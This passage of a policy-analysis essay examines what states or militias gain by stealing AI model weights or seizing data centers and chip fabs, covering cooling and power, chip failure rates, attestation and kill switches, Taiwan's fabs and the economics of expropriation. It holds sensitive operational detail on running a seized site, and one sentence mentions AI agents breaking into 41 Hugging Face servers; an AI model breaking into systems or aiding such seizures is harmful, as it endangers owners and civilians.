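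Stolen weights would stop earning money for a reseller in under six months, but their value to a state might even grow. Thiergart and colleagues argue that the value of leading models increasingly comes from the research they do inside the laboratory, and that models able to automate AI research could rapidly improve their successors. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index of AI capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a country whose best model is a year behind would close a 14-point gap at once by stealing the leading model. If the leader kept that pace and the country then advanced by 10 points a year on its own, it would take three and a half years to fall as far behind as before.

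That calculation assumes that the country can build on what it stole. It would need chips for experiments as well as for running the model, and the weights don't come with the methods that produced them. RAND's later study of those methods, by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, lists 44 ways to steal the methods, more than the earlier team found for weights. A state with plenty of chips and good engineers could probably learn a lot from a stolen model anyway, but a state without them would have a very capable model it couldn't improve, and might have to steal the next one too.

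## Whether a seized data center keeps working without its operators

Someone who seizes a whole data center gets chips, power and cooling together, while someone who copies a model's weights still has to find chips to run them. But the captor has to run the site without the company that kept it working. The gain depends on how long the site can run that way, and on how many of the missing people and parts the captor can replace.

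### The first hours

Cooling is the most urgent need. Suppose a rack gives off 150 kilowatts of heat, and the pipes in and around it hold 100 kilograms of water. If the pumps stop, the water warms by about 30°C in a minute and a half. Built-in protections then slow the chips and switch them off. A brief loss of power to the pumps during the fighting could stop the site, though most of the hardware should survive.

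A captor who loses the grid connection can't run a large campus on diesel for long. Generators get roughly four kilowatt-hours from a liter of fuel, so a one-gigawatt campus would burn six million liters a day, about 200 road tankers' worth. Restarting on grid power is also delicate, so a captor would need the utility's engineers to cooperate. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of training a model on 16,384 chips, reports that power use could jump or fall by tens of megawatts when the chips all started or stopped together, which strained the grid.

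A captor would need fast internet links to serve the public. Training mostly uses the network inside the campus, however, so a captor who already had the training data could train models offline.

The captor also needs administrator credentials, the passwords and digital keys used to manage the machines. The owner can revoke them from headquarters within minutes of hearing about the attack. To copy weights from machines that are still running, soldiers would have to arrive before the credentials are revoked and bring a skilled engineer.

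### The first weeks

A captor without credentials can wipe the servers and install new software, since someone with physical access can usually reset the hardware. If each server took an hour, 20 technicians working ten-hour days could finish the 2,048 servers of the Llama 3 cluster in about ten days. Wiping destroys the stored data, but the captor probably couldn't have read it, because owners usually encrypt their storage and keep the keys on other systems.

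The owner's software is harder to replace, and a large site can do much less without it. In ordinary large-scale training, one failed chip stops all the others until engineers or automatic tools restart the job. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, estimate that at 100,000 chips something fails every 18 minutes. Restarting takes up to ten minutes, so the chips do useful work only 8/18, or 44%, of the time. The team, mostly from Meta, wrote software that restarts only the affected group of chips while the rest carry on, which raised the useful share to 80%. A captor with the same chips and ordinary software would get little more than half as much training done. This disadvantage shrinks with time, because Meta has published the method, and it matters less for serving users, where a fault stops only a few chips.

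Customers are likely to leave at once. Several of the largest sites serve only one or two AI companies, which would stop sending work to a building controlled by an enemy. Hospitals and banks wouldn't send their data there either. The original business would be gone, but the captor could use the chips for its own projects or rent them to buyers who can't get such chips legally. Either use might be worth a lot to a government.

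### How fast the chips fail

Over months, hardware breaks and the captor needs spare parts. Meta's Llama 3 paper provides the best-known figures. Over 54 days, 419 unexpected interruptions stopped the training run. Faulty chips caused 148 of them and faults in the chips' memory another 72. If each of these 220 faults disabled a different chip, the yearly failure rate is

*f* = (220/16,384) × (365/54) ≈ 9.1%

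A server with eight chips has all of them working after a year with probability

(1 − *f*)⁸ ≈ 0.47

So 47% of the servers would still be complete after a year without spares.

Meta's table attributes 30.1% of interruptions to faulty chips, although 148 out of 419 is 35.3%. The counts in the table add up to 419, so the percentage is probably wrong, and the 9.1% still holds. The assumption that every fault makes a chip unusable is a bigger problem. *Leto* (2026), a paper on restarting training after a fault, points out that a memory error can end a job but leave the chip usable. It cites a study of 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, where restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures, and a smaller study where it resolved 73%.

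The Llama 3 figures are also old. Salpekar and colleagues report newer ones from a job on about 32,000 chips, which had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day, compared with 3.8 in the Llama 3 run. Chip and memory faults caused 205 of the newer job's 678 interruptions. With eight chips per server, those faults amount to 3.2% of chips a year, about a third of the Llama 3 rate.

IBM's failure rate falls in between. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's report that 2% to 5% of its hardware failed each month and that many of the failures needed repair by the vendor. The table treats that percentage as a share of servers.

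| Basis for the estimate | Chips lost in a year | Servers still complete after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 run, every fault kills a chip | 9.1% | 47% | 22% |
| Llama 3 run, a restart fixes 22.7% of faults | 7.0% | 56% | 31% |
| Llama 3 run, a restart fixes 73% of faults | 2.5% | 82% | 67% |
| Meta's newer run on 32,000 chips | 3.2% | 77% | 60% |
| IBM, 2–5% of servers a month | – | 54–78% | 29–62% |

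Even in the most pessimistic row, where 9.1% of the chips have failed, technicians could still fill about 1,860 of the Llama 3 cluster's 2,048 servers by moving working chips out of broken ones. If they left every chip in place, only about 960 servers would be complete. A skilled technician with the right tools is therefore almost as useful to the captor as a supply of new chips, at least in the first year.

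Fully working units would be rarer among newer racks, which hold 72 chips each. If 3.2% of chips failed each year, only about one in ten of these racks would have every chip working after a year, and at 9.1% almost none would. But the average rack would still have 65 to 70 working chips, so the captor would mostly need software that can work around the failed ones.

These sums cover only the chips and their memory. Salpekar and colleagues traced a growing number of failures to a bug in the storage drives' built-in software that could stop a drive from recording new data. A normal customer gets a fix from the manufacturer, but a captor might see one drive after another fail from the same bug without knowing the cause.

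Spares run out quickly too. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes training a model on 60 servers, with four more in reserve and hardware problems almost every week. If each problem had permanently disabled a server, the reserve would have lasted about a month. Skilled staff also prevent failures. The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) reports that engineers cut their cluster's daily hardware failure rate from 2% to 0.1%, mainly by tracking down recurring faults. A captor who seized a new site before its engineers had done this work could face much higher failure rates than those in the table.

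Most captors would still lose more to obsolescence than to breakdowns. As in the New Carlisle example, a site that adds no chips keeps about 30% of its original share of world compute after a year. If it also lost the use of 53% of its servers, it would keep 14%.

### What owners and chipmakers can switch off remotely

Besides revoking credentials, owners can use license checks to deny a captor some software. A program with such a check stops or slows down unless it can regularly confirm with the vendor that someone has paid. These checks affect some commercial management tools more than the chips, which can run free software.

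Attestation is a way for a chip to prove what it is running. It works in three steps:

1. A program on the server asks the chip for measurements of its built-in software and settings.
2. The chip signs them with a secret key that the manufacturer put there.
3. A verification service compares the measurements with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail.

An owner can have the keys to encrypted weights sent only to machines that pass a check of their software, called attestation. A captor who reinstalled the software would fail the check and be unable to decrypt the weights, but could still use the chips for anything else. Intel already offers an attestation service that supports NVIDIA's H100 and B200 chips.

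NVIDIA runs its own monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, which uses attestation on the company's two newest generations of chips. Customers install a small program that reports each chip's condition but can't change any settings. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the service as a check against smuggling. The service already monitors more than 100,000 chips, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). NVIDIA has not said when the requirement will start, according to *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (Voltgrid News, 2026).

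Regulators could also check a chip's location by timing its replies. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that replies to a trusted server within *t* milliseconds can be at most 100*t* kilometers away, since the signal has to travel both ways. The best accuracy is about 20 miles (32 kilometers), according to Voltgrid News, which corresponds to a reply in about a third of a millisecond. *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, concludes that such a system is affordable and would produce leads on smugglers, but has significant shortcomings.

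A location check is of little use when a data center is seized, mainly because the chips haven't moved. The data center still passes, and the check can't show who is using the chips. The check becomes useful only if the captor moves the chips elsewhere.

The proposed Chip Security Act would require checks of this kind on exported AI chips. In November 2026, it was one of three chip bills under consideration for the Senate's annual defense bill (Newsroom America, *Media Monitor*, 2026). The 2025 version, posted by Rep. Huizenga's office (*Chip Security Act*, 2025), ordered a study of ways to change how illegally acquired chips work. The later version that Huizenga offered to the House (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026) omits that study and states that nothing in the text directs the government to require a kill switch. It also exempts chips in the United States, where most of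 the world's AI compute is.

| Control | Status in December 2026 | Effect on a captor who holds the building |
|---|---|---|
| Revoking credentials | In use | Blocks access to data and management tools until the captor reinstalls |
| License checks | In use for some software | Removes some tools |
| Attestation | Available on recent NVIDIA chips | Keeps encrypted weights locked, but the chips still run |
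| Fleet Intelligence | Available; NVIDIA plans to require it of non-US neoclouds | Almost none, since the captor can uninstall it |
| Legally required location checks | Proposed for exported chips | Almost none while the chips stay put |
| Kill switch in the chip | NVIDIA says its chips have none | Would stop the chips if the captor couldn't remove it |

NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that a kill switch would be a gift to hackers. NVIDIA has a commercial reason to say this, because foreign customers would be wary of chips that the US government could turn off. But the argument has some force here, because an enemy who gained control of such a switch could shut down many data centers without sending soldiers to any of them. Chipmaking machines may be easier to disable from abroad, since they depend more on their manufacturer.

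### The Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant

Russian troops captured Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, the largest in Europe, in March 2022. Its six reactors could generate almost six gigawatts, enough to power four or five campuses the size of New Carlisle. For the next six months, Ukrainian staff kept some of the reactors running under Russian guard, and the electricity still went to Ukraine's grid. The last reactor stopped generating that September.

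The plant has since needed outside electricity to cool its nuclear fuel, which gives off heat long after a reactor shuts down. In June 2026, a strike on a substation cut off the supply for the 19th time in the war, and emergency diesel generators powered the cooling for nearly three days, according to Space War's *Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant reconnected to grid*. A later outage lasted 18 days, until the UN's nuclear agency arranged a local ceasefire so that crews could clear mines and repair the line, according to World Nuclear News' *Zaporizhzhia reconnected to external power after 18 days* (2026). The Moscow Times' *Zaporizhzhia Nuclear Plant Relying on Generators Again After Losing Internal Power Supply* (2026) reports that the plant was back on its generators by 8 November.

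Russia had plenty of people who understood the plant, since its state nuclear company runs reactors of the same Soviet design at home, so this case doesn't prove that soldiers can't run advanced technology. The bigger obstacles seem to have been the nearby front line, the damaged power lines, and the destruction in 2023 of the Kakhovka dam, which drained the reservoir that supplied the plant's cooling water. The staff also shrank from about 11,500 before the war to about 4,500 by early 2024, after Russia had barred workers who refused contracts with the plant's new operator.

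Ukraine lost nearly all of the plant's output, and Russia gained none of it. The same could easily happen with an occupied data center near a front line, since it also depends on a few large power lines. A data center would be safer to leave idle than a reactor, but it would lose more of its value while idle. Reactors last for decades, while servers depreciated evenly over five years would have lost about 85% of their value between September 2022 and December 2026.

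### Captors who kept the staff working

Other captors have got useful work out of the staff they found. After Germany invaded Norway in 1940, it took over the supply of heavy water from the Vemork plant, where Norwegian employees kept working and increased output. Islamic State kept many Syrian oil fields running in the 2010s, partly by offering engineers good salaries. In 2022, Russian troops held one shift of workers at the closed Chernobyl plant for more than three weeks, and the workers kept the spent fuel safe.

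Captive experts are also dangerous to rely on. Jomar Brun, who ran heavy water production at Vemork, secretly slowed production by contaminating the equipment. He then escaped to Britain and helped plan the 1943 raid that wrecked the equipment. Sabotage might be even easier in a data center, where an administrator could corrupt a training run without the guards noticing. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to seven servers. Finding the cause took several hours to several days, even though nobody was trying to hide it.

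Different captors would have very different chances of keeping or replacing the staff.

A **domestic government** has the best chance of keeping a seized data center running. It can order the company to keep operating and the utility to keep supplying power, and most employees would probably keep working if they were still paid. The US government could also give orders to NVIDIA, so it could use remote controls itself rather than have them used against it. Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates could compel local staff but not an American chipmaker or cloud company, and if the US government objected, they would have to manage without new parts or software fixes.

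A foreign occupier can bring engineers and parts from home if it has them. China has more of both than most countries. Reuters reported in 2025 that about a dozen small firms in Shenzhen were repairing NVIDIA chips that the United States doesn't allow China to buy. If the power lines were too exposed to attack, an occupier could also ship the chips home. It would then face losses from transport and reassembly instead of from running a data center in a war zone.

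An **irregular force** would struggle to run more than a small part of a campus because it would have few technicians and no control over the utility. It could shut a site down, as a paramilitary group did with telecom data centers in Sudan. It might do better to take just two eight-chip servers, which together could run a leading open model. They need about 20 kilowatts, which a truck-mounted generator can supply with 120 liters of diesel a day.

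### AI agents in place of the missing operators

AI agents that can administer computer systems might remove much of this problem. They can read error logs, install software and write configuration files at any hour, so the captor would depend less on staff who might flee. A captor would need only a couple of working servers to run an agent, and could bring the model on a portable drive. An open model would be safer for the captor than a commercial service, because the provider could cut off access.

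Large sites already run day to day with little human help. In the Llama 3 training run, people had to intervene significantly only three times in 54 days. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a cluster of about 2,000 AI chips where software automatically resolved 43% of hardware failures in March 2025 and 98% in July. When Salpekar and colleagues deliberately caused about 1,500 failures, their diagnostic tool identified the faulty server 98% of the time.

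But this evidence comes from specialized tools that engineers had built for machines they knew and could log in to. An agent in a seized data center would have to work out an unfamiliar system after the owner had revoked the credentials and perhaps damaged the software on purpose. Agents have some ability to get past such barriers, as the ones that broke into 41 Hugging Face servers showed. Nobody seems to have published a test in which an agent restarted a large site under those conditions, so it is unclear how much of the first weeks' work an agent could do, but it would be unwise to assume that it could do very little.

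Agents can help less with physical repairs. In the *SIGMA* cluster, the time needed to repair a server depended mainly on when the chip supplier's technicians could come, however well the software worked. An agent could talk an untrained soldier through replacing a memory module or a pump, but the soldier would still need the part. Agents would therefore be more useful to an occupier that has a supply of parts than to a rebel group, whose data center could stop working because of a broken pump even if a very capable agent ran it.

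## What a captured chip fab could make

A fab uses up chemicals, gases and machine parts every day, so its captor would depend on suppliers from the start, whereas a seized data center could run for months on the chips already inside it. Fabs are also the hardest of the AI assets to loot. The lithography machines that print the finest circuits are about the size of a city bus, cost more than €200 million each, and work only in extremely clean buildings.

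### How much of the supply is in Taiwan

Fabs are more concentrated than any other AI asset. Even Google has only about a quarter of the world's AI compute, while TSMC makes an estimated 90% of the most advanced logic chips. The 72.5% in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) is the company's share of the pure-play foundry market (firms that only make chips for others), and it includes older kinds of chips and TSMC's plants abroad. Neither figure is Taiwan's share of AI chips, which is probably above 80%, since TSMC makes nearly all the leading American designs and does most of its advanced work on the island.

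Plants elsewhere are slowly reducing that share. TSMC's first Arizona fab began making NVIDIA's Blackwell processors in 2025, although the wafers still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. TSMC is now installing machines in the second, which should reach volume production in the third quarter of 2027, earlier than planned, according to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese account of TSMC's October earnings call. The company is also considering Texas. But over the next few years it plans 13 advanced fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan and only five or six abroad, so about 70% of the new plants will be in Taiwan too.

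### What a fab uses up

Production starts with a design from a customer such as NVIDIA. Specialists turn it into a set of stencil-like masks, one for each layer of the chip. Machines coat a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive liquid called photoresist, project a mask's pattern onto it, etch the pattern into the wafer and wash it. They repeat this for dozens of layers, so a wafer spends three months or more in the fab. Another plant then packages the finished processors with memory chips.

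The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. ASML's machines produce it by firing a laser at about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second, or 4.3 billion a day if they run around the clock. The mirror that collects the light gradually gets dirty. If it lost 0.05% of its reflectivity with every billion droplets, the machine would lose 18% of its light in three months and 54% in a year, and would print wafers correspondingly more slowly. Engineers therefore have to replace the mirror regularly with parts from ASML.

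Accidents show how easily a fab stops. In June 2019, a 13-minute power cut at a memory plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, disrupted production for about a month. A winter storm in February 2021 shut Samsung's fab in Austin, Texas, which took about six weeks to recover. TSMC lost about $550 million in revenue in early 2019 because one supplier's photoresist was contaminated.

Shortages act more slowly. When Japan restricted exports of three chipmaking materials to South Korea in July 2019, Korean companies had enough stock for a few months at most, but their fabs never stopped because Japan kept granting some licenses and the companies found other suppliers. An occupier under sanctions would have fewer such options. The timings below are rough estimates based on these incidents and on typical stocks.

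| Input | Main source | Likely effect if it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Taiwan's grid, which runs mostly on imported fuel | Output stops at once, and a restart takes weeks |
| Process engineers | TSMC's own staff | Yield starts to fall within days or weeks |
| Photoresist, other chemicals and gases | Japan, Taiwan, the United States, Europe | Output falls within weeks and stops within about three months |
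| EUV servicing and parts | ASML | Some machines stop within weeks, most within a year |
| Parts for other machines | The United States, Japan, the Netherlands | Bottlenecks appear within one to three months |
| New designs | NVIDIA and other customers | Old designs still work, but fall behind within a year or two |

Yield, the share of chips that work, matters as much as output. If a wafer has *D* defects per square centimeter, scattered at random, then the share of chips of area *A* with no defect is

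*Y* = e^(−*AD*)

NVIDIA's H100 covers about 8.1 square centimeters and a phone processor about one, so dirt and badly tuned machines ruin AI chips first.

| Defects per square centimeter | Flawless phone chips | Flawless H100-size chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 44% |
| 0.2 | 82% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 2% |

Manufacturers can sell many flawed AI processors by switching off the faulty parts, so the real losses would be smaller. Still, if a captor's engineers let the defect rate rise fivefold, the fab could keep making phone chips but produce very few large AI processors.

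A lucky captor might gain a lot in the first weeks. Suppose a fab that normally finishes 20,000 wafers of AI processors a month ran for six weeks on the materials it had in stock. At 50 usable processors per wafer, it would make 1.5 million. If each matched an H100, together they would have as much computing power as Colossus 2. But each H100 needs five stacks of high-bandwidth memory, so the captor would also need 7.5 million stacks, and South Korean companies make most of the supply. The fab's power would have to stay on for all six weeks, despite the fighting.

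### Switching the machines off

ASML and TSMC may be able to end production sooner. In May 2024, Bloomberg cited anonymous sources who said both companies had ways to disable the most advanced machines if China invaded, and that ASML had assured the Dutch government it could do so remotely (carried by TechCentral, 2024). The sources said EUV machines need regular updates as well as servicing, and that ASML can force a shutdown as part of this support.

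How well this would work depends on details that neither company has published. If a machine stops only on command, soldiers could prevent the shutdown by cutting the cable first, but doing so would disable a machine that stops after going too long without a signal from ASML. Engineers who had the machine for years might find a way around either design. The switch may not matter much anyway because, as Evertiq noted in *ASML*, EUV machines need many technicians, who would be unlikely to stay through an invasion.

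TSMC has long maintained that seizing its factories by force would be useless. Mark Liu, then its chairman, told CNN in 2022 that an invasion would make them "non-operable" because they need a constant connection to the outside world for chemicals, spare parts and software diagnosis, as van Gerven reports in *TSMC chairman*. Liu had good reason to say this, since TSMC is safer if Beijing believes it. Earlier that year, a senior Chinese government economist, who seems not to have believed it, had urged China to seize TSMC if the West ever imposed sanctions like those on Russia, according to Thubron in *TSMC chairman says "nobody can control TSMC by force"*.

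The accidents support Liu's view for the most advanced plants, but a fab without EUV could still make older chips. TSMC made NVIDIA's A100, the leading AI processor of 2020, without EUV. An A100 does about a third as many 8-bit calculations a second as an H100. The Chinese company SMIC already makes similarly advanced chips, so capturing such a fab would let China make more older AI chips but would give it no new ability.

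China could also learn from what it captured. Anyone who gets into a fab's computers can copy the settings for each manufacturing step, much as a thief can copy model weights. The EUV machines would be worth taking apart even if they never ran again. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype EUV machine that had not yet made working chips. Studying a few dozen captured machines might save them years.

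### Whether conquering an advanced economy pays

Political scientists have argued about this kind of conquest since the 1990s. In *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996), Peter Liberman studied five occupations of industrial societies, including Nazi rule in Western Europe and Japan's empire, and found that ruthless occupiers could suppress resistance and extract a great deal. He argued that modern economies made this easier, because city dwellers who grow no food must work or starve, and the technology that helps people organize also helps the police watch them. His findings challenged a common assumption that a modern population would resist through strikes, sabotage and slow work until the conquest was no longer worthwhile.

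Brooks (1999) objects in *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest* that Liberman's cases are not typical. A country that is easy to conquer is probably also easy to occupy, so France in 1940 is weak evidence of how Britain would have behaved. The only case after 1945, the Soviet empire in Eastern Europe, fits Liberman's thesis worst. As late as 1988, a report put the Soviet subsidy to these allies at $17 billion a year.

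Brooks's main argument is that a captured factory is worth less when the rest of its supply chain is abroad, even if nobody resists the invader. Suppose the factory makes car transmissions, and other countries make the engines and bodies. To make whole cars, the invader would have to build the missing plants, convert existing ones or buy the parts abroad, all of which cost money. It could sell the transmissions instead, but the carmaker would soon look for a safer supplier and stop investing in the factory. The Dutch government faced a version of this problem in 2025 when it intervened in the chipmaker Nexperia, which packaged most of its chips in China.

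Knowledge-based industries also suffer under occupation because investors are reluctant to finance new ideas when a ruler may confiscate the profits. The occupier has to supervise the workers too, and Brooks points out that a supervisor often can't tell whether an expert is shirking or thinking about a hard problem. Fab engineers do this kind of thinking when they search for the cause of a falling yield. Brooks extended the analysis in *Producing Security* (2005), which treats the way multinational companies organize production as a bigger influence on security than trade is.

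Taiwan meets some of the conditions in each argument.

| Condition | Argument it supports | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|
| Occupier is ruthless and plans to stay | Liberman | Probably holds, given China's aims and its record in Xinjiang |
| People depend on the occupier for food and fuel | Liberman | Holds, since Taiwan imports most of its food and nearly all its energy |
| Production is spread across many countries | Brooks | Holds strongly for advanced chips |
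| Experts can flee or hold back effort | Brooks | Partly holds, though China has chip engineers who speak the same language |
| New investment dries up | Brooks | Partly holds, since the Chinese state could pay |
| Customers can switch to other suppliers | Brooks | Fails for several years |
| Investment abroad is a cheaper route than conquest | Brooks | Fails for advanced AI chips, because of export controls |

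Brooks is more convincing on advanced fabs, largely because Liberman set aside the cost of the war and of sanctions by other countries in order to isolate what an occupier could extract. That is reasonable for a Belgian coal mine, which produces coal whether or not Britain opposes the occupation, but not for a fab, because sanctions could cut off the Dutch parts and Japanese photoresist it needs to produce anything.

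But Brooks's scheme also has a gap here, because he allows that a captor who holds an important stage of production with few substitutes could have real bargaining power. TSMC is an extreme example. Its chairman, C.C. Wei, said in June that customers already wanted more than it could supply (Wang 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). China might therefore offer to reopen the fabs if the allies sent parts and dropped their sanctions. If they accepted, China would capture far more than it could by force alone. The allies would know that any deal would leave China in control of their chip supply, but after a year or two without new chips, some of them might accept.

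### Breaking the nest

McKinney and Harris (2021), in *Broken Nest*, propose removing that prospect by threatening to destroy TSMC's plants if China invades. They suggest an automatic mechanism that would destroy the plants once an invasion was certain, plans to evacuate the engineers, and a ban on chip exports to China. They also suggest that Taiwan could aim missiles at fabs on the mainland. They don't expect any single threat to deter China, and they would also pair the threats with assurances from the United States that it has no plans to support Taiwan's independence.

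McKinney and Harris see the main difficulty as making the threat to destroy the fabs credible. Once Chinese troops had landed, blowing up the fabs would destroy Taiwan's most valuable industry without driving the troops out, so Beijing might doubt that anyone would do it. An automatic trigger would address that doubt but could go off by mistake. A 1% chance of a false alarm each year becomes an 18% chance over twenty years.

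Engineers would have to evacuate during the buildup to an invasion, when their departure would cause panic and shut down production. A Chinese analyst with navy connections told McKinney and Harris that China's goal was to complete a successful invasion in 14 hours. Once the invasion began, flying out 10,000 engineers with three relatives each would take more than 130 flights of 300 people through a war zone.

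Their precedent is Sweden, which made a similar threat about its iron mines to deter Nazi Germany. Germany never invaded, but it had little need to, because Sweden sold it the ore for most of the war. China can't buy the most advanced AI chips that way, so the Swedish case is weak evidence that the threat would work in Taiwan.

*Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?*, a reply in The National Interest, argues that destroying TSMC would help China, because Taiwan's own missiles need advanced chips, and that a chip embargo on China would be better. Taiwan's intelligence chief, Chen Ming-tong, told legislators in October 2022 that destroying the plants was unnecessary because they couldn't produce advanced chips without foreign equipment.

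Chen is probably right about the first year, but a fab that has stopped for lack of parts can restart after a settlement, while a destroyed one takes years to replace. The threat to destroy the fabs therefore matters mainly if China is patient and expects sanctions to weaken, because it removes the prospect of a settlement that would make conquest worthwhile.

### Stopping everyone else's chips

The proposal assumes that China wants the fabs to keep working. This was reasonable in 2021, when TSMC was China's most important chip supplier and Chinese plants made only 6% of the chips the country used. Export controls have since cut China off from TSMC's best AI chips, while American companies have come to depend more on those chips. A Chinese government that mainly wanted to slow American AI could see destroying the fabs as a benefit.

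A simple calculation shows roughly how large that benefit might be. By one tally of known clusters, the United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China. Suppose the fabs stop, American compute grows by only 20% a year from other plants, and Chinese compute doubles each year with domestic chips. The American lead shrinks to 2.5 times after two years, and China catches up in just under four. If Chinese compute grows by only 40% a year, catching up takes nearly 13 years. The slower rate may be more realistic, because China's chipmakers still use many imported machines and parts, and a war would probably end those supplies.

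China would also lose the Taiwanese chips it still buys for phones, cars and factories, along with much of its foreign trade. Because of these losses, China is unlikely to start a war for denial alone. But if it had already decided to fight over Taiwan for other reasons, it would have less reason to spare the fabs. It could stop them with missiles or a blockade of fuel shipments, without landing troops.

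## What governments lose when they expropriate knowledge-intensive assets

A government can take over a company on its own territory by decree, without having to fight its way to a fab as an invader would. In 1971 the economist Raymond Vernon explained why governments so often turn on foreign investors, a pattern he called the obsolescing bargain. Before a mining company has dug anything, it can threaten to go elsewhere, so the government attracts it with low taxes. Once the company has spent its money on a mine it can't move, the government can demand more, up to complete expropriation. Eden, Lenway and Schuler's *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (2004) explains that time also helps the government because local firms learn the trade and, if the mine proves very profitable, the original terms start to look too generous.

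Investors can make it harder for governments to take their assets without paying. Kennecott, an American copper company, did this by building alliances inside and outside Chile. When Chile nationalized its copper mines in 1971, Kennecott got nearly full compensation, while its American rival Anaconda got none.

### When seizure pays

A simple rule captures most of this. Let *V* be the asset's yearly value, *t* the share the government already collects in tax, *d* the share of value that seizure destroys, and *C* the yearly cost of retaliation. Seizure pays when

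(1 − *d*)*V* − *C* > *tV*

or *d* < 1 − *t* − *C*/*V*. If *V* is 10, *t* is 0.2 and *C* is 1, seizure pays only if it destroys less than 70% of the value.

| Change from the example | Seizure pays if *d* is below |
|---|---|
| None (*V* = 10, *t* = 0.2, *C* = 1) | 0.70 |
| The asset's value doubles to 20 | 0.75 |
| The asset's value falls to 2 | 0.30 |
| The government already collects half (*t* = 0.5) | 0.40 |
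| Retaliation costs 5 instead of 1 | 0.30 |

The record for oil fits the rule fairly well. In *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector* (2011), Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin found that nationalizations from 1960 to 2006 were more likely when oil prices were high and political institutions weak. A government could respond to high prices by raising taxes and leaving the more efficient company in charge, so it isn't obvious why it would seize the wells. In a summary for the economics site VoxEU, they argue that the government both signs the contract and enforces it, so only the hope of future revenue restrains it, and when prices are high enough, the immediate gain outweighs that hope.

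*Why do leaders nationalize the oil industry?* (Mahdavi 2014) adds evidence on *t* and *C*. Britain took most of the profit from Iran's oil, and Iran nationalized in 1951, when prices were low. Saudi Arabia split profits almost equally with its American partners and did not begin nationalizing until 1974. Nationalizations also came in waves, probably because each one made retaliation against the next less likely. If *C* in the example falls from 5 to 1, a government can lose up to 70% of the asset's value, instead of 30%, before seizing it leaves the government worse off.

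Investment treaties have since raised *C*, and *Obsolescence of the obsolescing bargain* argues that they now protect investors even from renegotiation. But an arbitration award protects an investor only to the extent that the investor can collect it. Venezuela pushed ConocoPhillips out of its oil projects in 2007. Arbitrators awarded the company about $8.7 billion in 2019, and it then spent years in American courts trying to collect.

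### How much value oil seizures destroyed

Estimates of *d* for oil range from almost nothing to almost everything. After Iran nationalized its oil industry in 1951, the British technicians left and Britain organized a boycott. Iranian output fell from more than 650,000 barrels a day in 1950 to under 30,000 in 1952, a loss of over 95%. Saudi Arabia bought out Aramco's American owners in stages, finishing in 1980. They stayed on to provide services, and production hardly suffered.

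When Venezuela's government drove out its own oil experts, it lost roughly a sixth of production. In December 2002, managers and workers at the state oil company, PDVSA, joined a strike meant to force out President Hugo Chávez, and output fell from about 3 million barrels a day to a few hundred thousand. Chávez dismissed some 18,000 people, nearly half the workforce, but output recovered to about 2.5 million barrels a day in 2003 and stayed near that level for a decade. The government's oil income still rose, because oil prices more than tripled between 2003 and 2008.

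The full damage took longer to appear. By 2020 output had fallen to about 500,000 barrels a day, after years of poor maintenance, too little investment, and finally American sanctions. Nobody can say how much of that decline the dismissals caused. But old wells keep producing for years after the people who planned them have gone, so a government can underestimate the loss at first.

### Russia's takeovers after 2022

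Western companies in Russia made products ranging from yogurt to cars, so what happened to their businesses shows how *d* varies with the product. In 2023, the Russian state took over management of the local subsidiaries of the energy companies Fortum and Uniper, then those of the food company Danone and the brewer Carlsberg. Fortum wrote off €1.7 billion. The power stations kept running, and Carlsberg's subsidiary, Baltika, kept brewing its Russian brands after Carlsberg withdrew Baltika's licenses for foreign brands. Carlsberg sold the business in December 2024 for about $320 million.

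By late 2024, Russia required foreign companies that left by selling their business to accept a discount of at least 60% and pay 35% of its market value to the state budget. If the business was worth $100 million, the buyer paid at most $40 million, the state took $35 million and the seller kept at most $5 million. Most of the value went to the buyer, who was often well connected.

Russia's car industry fared much worse. In 2022, the French company Renault sold its majority stake in AvtoVAZ, the maker of Lada cars, to a Russian state institute, reportedly for one ruble. Foreign parts had stopped arriving, and AvtoVAZ restarted production with a simplified model that had no airbags. Russian car output fell by 67% that year. Sanctions and departing suppliers contributed more to that fall than the change of owner did, but a government that seizes a complex business usually faces all three at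 once.

Russian airlines did better than this comparison suggests. They kept more than 400 aircraft, worth around $10 billion, that belonged to foreign leasing companies, although Boeing and Airbus could no longer supply parts. Many were still flying years later because the airlines stripped some planes to repair others and bought parts through third countries. Losing these suppliers raised costs but did not ground the fleet, much as export controls have raised the price of AI chips in China without keeping them out.

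### Plausible values for an AI company

An oil well goes on producing the same oil, but an AI company has to keep improving its product. Suppose a government seizes one and all the researchers leave. The existing models still work, but the price customers will pay for a given level of ability falls about 13-fold a year, on Epoch AI's estimate. If the company goes on selling the same amount, its average revenue over the first year is

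(1 − 1/13)/ln 13 ≈ 0.36

of the original rate, so *d* is 0.64. In the second year it is 0.97. With *V* = 10, *t* = 0.2 and *C* = 1, the government nets 2.6 in the first year, slightly more than the 2 it would have collected in tax. In the second it loses 0.7. Over two years it ends up with 1.9 instead of 4, even if the company would not have grown at all.

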